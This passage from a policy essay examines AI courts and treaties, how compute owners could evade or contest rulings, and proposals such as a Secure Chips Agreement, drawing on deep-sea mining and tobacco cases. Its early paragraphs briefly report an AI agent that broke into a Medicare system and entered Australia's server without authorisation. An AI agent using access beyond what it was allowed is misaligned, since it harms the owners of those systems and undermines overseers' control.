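Companies could also set up their own courts. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents about how their models should behave, and *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that each company create a court to interpret its own document. Users would report responses that seemed to break the rules with the press of a button, and the model would report unclear cases. AI would sort the reports and pass the few new and important ones to perhaps five to seven full-time staff, who would invite public comments, decide the cases and publish their reasons. The company would train its next model on these opinions, and current models could consult them.

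This might well produce better-behaved models. A ruling that an agent must stop when a website refuses to give it data could have prevented the Medicare break-in, if the company had trained the agent to follow that ruling. Published opinions would also let customers predict what a model will do, and let critics see where the company's principles conflict.

But the company would write the rules, appoint and pay the judges, and decide whether to carry out their rulings. It could dismiss a judge whose rulings cost it too much money. Also, the court would judge the model's behaviour, but much of Australia's complaint was about OpenAI's behaviour, including its decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards and its four-week delay in reporting what it had found. Australia would have had no button to press, because it was not using the model when the agent entered its server.

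Darmon and Reed put the court inside the company because, they argue, judges need technical knowledge and outsiders cannot change a model's weights. They also blame some of the failures of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions on users' posts, on the board being outside the company. By their count, the board issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years. Meta could reject its recommendations, though it does promise to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. Darmon and Reed leave open adding public officials, outside members or judges elected by users later.

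The argument about weights is mistaken because making a ruling is separate from carrying it out. An outside court could publish an opinion and order the company to train its model on it, just as the Trail Smelter arbitrators set emission limits and left the company to run the furnaces. Outside judges would learn less about the model and work more slowly, which may be acceptable for a few serious disputes but not for thousands of questions about how a chatbot should answer. An internal court could handle those questions, and its published opinions would be useful evidence if a foreign government later accused the company of ignoring its own rules.

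## How could owners of compute resist or avoid a ruling?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so carrying out a ruling on a training run will often depend on one of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google has the largest share, about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed.

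Some leading developers own very few chips. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the main owners listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. One H100 equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Capacity used in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
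| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

These figures are rough. OpenAI's could be anywhere between 1.25 and 2.19 million, and Google DeepMind may have used more.

The ownership data isn't broken down by country, but the largest known sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, though another Epoch AI page lists it at 1,246, which would put it first. Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, is third at 824 megawatts. Chinese companies probably keep most of their chips in China,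 though they can also rent capacity abroad. Epoch's estimates exclude the chips they smuggle in.

### Who should receive the order?

It can be unclear who owns a chip. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, because a technology company may own a data centre jointly with outside investors or pledge it as security for a loan. The user may also be a different company from the owner. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic as its user. Both companies are American, so an order to the United States would cover them.

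Using a site abroad could involve more governments in a dispute. Suppose an American cloud company owns 10,000 chips in a building that a Singaporean firm runs in Johor, Malaysia. A French developer rents the chips to train a model above the treaty's limit, and a Japanese carmaker pays for the model. Another member complains, and the judges want to suspend the training run.

| Company | What it could do | Drawback |
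|---|---|---|
| French developer | Stop the run and save the weights and logs | It gains from delay |
| American chip owner | Suspend the developer's account | The developer can continue elsewhere |
| Singaporean operator | Cut the power | Other customers' chips may stop too |
| Japanese customer | Stop paying | The run can continue |

The judges should address France first, because France has authority over the developer, and only the developer can stop the run wherever it goes. They would also want the United States to make the cloud company suspend the account, in case the developer stalled. Malaysia could send police to the building if both failed, but Japan could do little.

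The order would bind all three governments only if the complaining state had sued each of them. A treaty could avoid this by requiring every member to help carry out an order, whichever state had lost. The order should also identify the developer and the model, because if it named only the data hall in Johor, the developer could obey it and carry on somewhere else.

### Moving the work

A developer can move a training run abroad in less time than it takes to convene a court. The earlier model has 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data. A saved copy of the unfinished model, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes up roughly 12 bytes per weight, or 1.2 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about a minute and a half. Sending the training data, at about four bytes per token, would take another hour and a half, unless the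 developer already had a copy there.

The developer would also need 10,000 free chips at the destination, close enough together to train one model. A small company might wait months for that many, but they would be about 0.6% of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Switching to a different type of chip can also cause delay, because engineers may have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Google's.

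A gigawatt site is much harder to move. Trucks and aircraft can carry the chips, but the owner needs another building with enough cooling and electricity, and even the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months. A company's more credible threat is to build its next site elsewhere. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch. If that continued, today's largest site would have only a quarter of the leader's capacity in 14 months, so a government that enforced an unwelcome ruling could keep the existing site but see it become less important.

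### The Metals Company

A company can also look for a government that does not accept the court. The clearest example comes from deep-sea mining. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), whose plans led Nauru to seek the advisory opinion of 2011, now belongs to the Canadian firm The Metals Company. NORI has had an exploration contract with the International Seabed Authority since July 2011. But the Authority has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has regularly missed its deadlines, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. In 2025 another of the firm's subsidiaries, TMC USA, asked the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permission to explore and mine many of the same areas.

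The United States has never ratified the law of the sea convention. Congress passed a seabed mining law in 1980 as an interim measure while governments negotiated the convention, and NOAA now relies on that law. Alberts and Alegría quote the agency's position in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, which is that mining the international seabed is a freedom of the high seas as long as states show reasonable regard for one another's interests. The International Seabed Authority and the European Commission dispute this. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that mining under American permits arguably violates customary international law, which can bind states that never joined a treaty.

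The Authority began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether some contractors were breaking their contracts. On 5 June 2026, NORI sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber and asked it to suspend the inquiry. According to *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), a press release from the law of the sea tribunal (ITLOS), the judges issued a unanimous order 43 days later. It allowed the inquiry to continue but required the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them. Within days, the Authority's council extended NORI's contract by five years after finding that it met the criteria for renewal.

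The Metals Company thus used the international court to protect its contract while another subsidiary sought a permit outside the system. It had no American mining permit in November 2026, and commercial deep-sea mining had not begun anywhere. On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December whether to certify its combined application to explore and mine (Boursorama, *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*). Certification means that the company appears capable and its plans appear sufficient, but it would still need a permit. Legal 500 reports that the company expects the process to finish by the first quarter of 2027. NOAA had already certified a separate exploration application, and conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration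 Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) sets out their case.

At least six other companies have filed applications under American law since April 2025. In the part of the Pacific that attracts the most interest, the areas they hold or have applied for under that law are together about half the size of those the Authority has assigned.

An AI developer in the United States would find this even easier. Its headquarters, chips and engineers would already be in a country outside the treaty, so it would not need a new subsidiary or a permit for a distant site. If a company operates both inside and outside the treaty countries, the treaty should apply to its whole corporate group. Otherwise one subsidiary could hold a licence and promise to obey the court while another trained the forbidden model.

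A company that moves outside a treaty's reach may still depend on suppliers in countries bound by it. Greenpeace, which opposes deep-sea mining, says TMC USA has turned to Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore company, for technology and infrastructure. Switzerland and the Netherlands have both joined the law of the sea convention, so they could try to stop Allseas from helping.

### Claims for compensation

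An owner could also comply and then demand compensation. Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to arbitration. They usually forbid expropriation without compensation. Expropriation includes seizing an investment and may include regulation that makes it nearly worthless. The treaties also require fair and equitable treatment, which protects investors against arbitrary decisions and broken assurances.

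The tobacco company Philip Morris tested both protections in a case against Uruguay. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet and allowed only one version of each brand, so that smokers would not think a "light" version was safer. Philip Morris withdrew seven of its 13 products and brought a claim in 2010 under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. It eventually asked for about $22 million. In July 2016 the arbitrators rejected the claim. They held that the business had kept much of its value and that the rules were a valid use of Uruguay's power to protect public health. They also found both rules reasonable, though one of the three arbitrators considered the limit on brand versions arbitrary. Philip Morris had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

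By this reasoning, the American cloud company would have a weak claim if Malaysia suspended one training run for a month, because the company could rent the chips to someone else. The claim would be much stronger if Malaysia confiscated the chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 10,000 chips would be worth about $310 million. Malaysia would have less evidence of danger than Uruguay, which could rely on decades of research into smoking. A reasoned ruling from an AI tribunal would help make up for this by showing that Malaysia had not acted on a whim.

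Companies sometimes move ownership to gain the protection of a more favourable investment treaty. After Australia announced plain cigarette packaging in 2010, Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a Hong Kong company the next year and sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear the claim, calling it an abuse of rights. That decision should stop a chip owner from reorganising after a dispute becomes foreseeable, but large cloud companies already have subsidiaries in many countries and may not need to reorganise. Members of an AI treaty could agree that obeying the tribunal does not breach their investment treaties with one another, though this would not bind countries outside the AI treaty.

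National constitutions protect property too. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Seizing chips would almost certainly count as such a taking. Pausing a training run might not, since the US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The president would also need legal authority to act. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. These protections mean that a government needs a suitable law in place before it enforces a ruling, and sometimes has to compensate chip owners, but they don't give owners a right to ignore the ruling.

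### Governments that need the company

A company may not have to go to court if the government that must enforce the ruling depends on the company. OpenAI has about a billion users and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even if the company made no threat, a minister deciding whether to stop its training might worry about losing investment or about the hospitals and tax offices that use its models.

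A government may also have its own reasons for wanting an industry to succeed. NOAA, which decides whether seabed mining companies meet the law's conditions, told Alberts and Alegría that it was working to keep bureaucracy from obstructing those companies. An American AI regulator with the same attitude might examine a developer's safety case less strictly than foreign judges would like, even if no one had bribed or pressured it.

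The court could come to depend on the companies, as evaluators already do. If judges wanted to rerun a disputed computing job, they might have to rent chips from the accused company's supplier. Members could reduce this risk by giving the court's experts a small data centre, unconnected to the companies' systems, for checking evidence.

But chip owners do not always share the developers' interests. Google rents chips to Anthropic but also competes with it, and SpaceX rents capacity to both. If a court suspended Anthropic's training, Google would lose some rent but might gain customers. A chip owner in that position might cut off a rival on a mere accusation, so the treaty should require a formal order before a cloud company suspends a customer under it.

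### What owners cannot easily replace

Owners of compute need new chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

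Cutting off a developer's supply of new chips would hurt it slowly. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a company of OpenAI's size received no new chips for a year while equally large rivals grew at that rate, it would end the year with a quarter of their capacity. But its existing chips would still work, and it would need fewer than 1% of them for the earlier 29-day run.

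Large data centres are easy to see and need a great deal of electricity, so a government can find and disconnect them. Smaller training runs are harder to find and stop this way. A run of 10²⁵ operations could use 10,000 H100s, which draw about 7 megawatts at full power. A whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the run could fit into a 14-megawatt building, while the New Carlisle site has more than 1,000 megawatts. Researchers also have not catalogued all the large sites. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%.

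Foreign customers are a further source of pressure, since members can refuse to let a company sell its models in their markets.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would take advantage of the concentration of chipmaking. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country whose oversight of frontier AI fell short of the standards of a proposed International AI Agency. A country that later met the standards could buy chips again. The proposal is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover it.

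The agreement would develop in four stages. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then make each holder responsible for passing chips on lawfully, and audit some of them at random. In the third stage, they would require security features inside the chips, perhaps including ways to confirm a chip's location or disable it remotely. They would refuse chips to countries outside the system only in the final stage.

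Random audits could detect secret transfers of chips even if inspectors checked only a small share of them. Suppose a registry lists a million chips in one country, and a company has secretly sent 10,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors asked to see 300 chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A single missing chip might be lost or broken, so inspectors would have to investigate further before accusing anyone. The audits would not detect chips that were never registered.

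The main purpose of Belfield's proposed agreement is to prevent "compute havens", countries whose weak rules attract developers much as tax havens attract money. Chip-producing countries would have good reason not to supply a haven that endangered them and undercut their own companies. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, that countries such as the United Arab Emirates might resent it, and that China might see it as hostile. He replies that American export controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least let an excluded country regain access to chips.

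This plan is convincing against a country that must import its chips. It would do much less in Kenya's case against the United States, which designs most of the chips, makes some of the equipment and is home to most of the large developers. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in theory withhold their parts of the supply chain, but would be very unlikely to because they rely on the United States for security. China is also building its own chips, including Huawei's Ascend line.

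An export ban takes effect slowly, which gives a court time to correct a mistake. A country that loses new shipments can keep running its existing chips for months while judges hear its objection, whereas a mistaken shutdown stops work at once. If the judges found that the country met the standards, exporters could resume deliveries before it had fallen far behind.

### Would public ownership help?

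Governments could buy the chips or build their own data centres. At the 2025 price, hardware equal to what OpenAI used at the end of that year would cost about $54 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. But a private owner could then no longer move the chips, claim compensation for them or lobby the government that regulated it.

Responsibility would also be clearer, because a state is responsible for what its own laboratories do. It is less clear for state-owned companies, because international law does not automatically treat their conduct as the state's. An AI treaty should say that members are responsible for every run on chips they own.

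A ruling could be harder to enforce against a state laboratory than against a private developer. A national regulator can make a private developer obey, but a government would have to enforce a judgment about a state laboratory against itself. Foreign courts can seize a company's property, but state immunity usually protects government property that has no commercial use. A state laboratory could also classify its work as a military secret, and an engineer who spoke to the judges might be prosecuted for espionage.

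Belfield's plan for a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would have some of the same effects. The partnership would gradually absorb its members' other frontier projects, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than leaving those projects to large companies or one country. A complaint from China would then be against a group of governments with a shared investment in the project. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage.

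Governments could instead own enough compute to run their hospitals, tax offices and other essential services, and leave frontier training to private developers. An order to stop a developer's data centre would then be less likely to interrupt those services, so a government would have less reason to ignore it.
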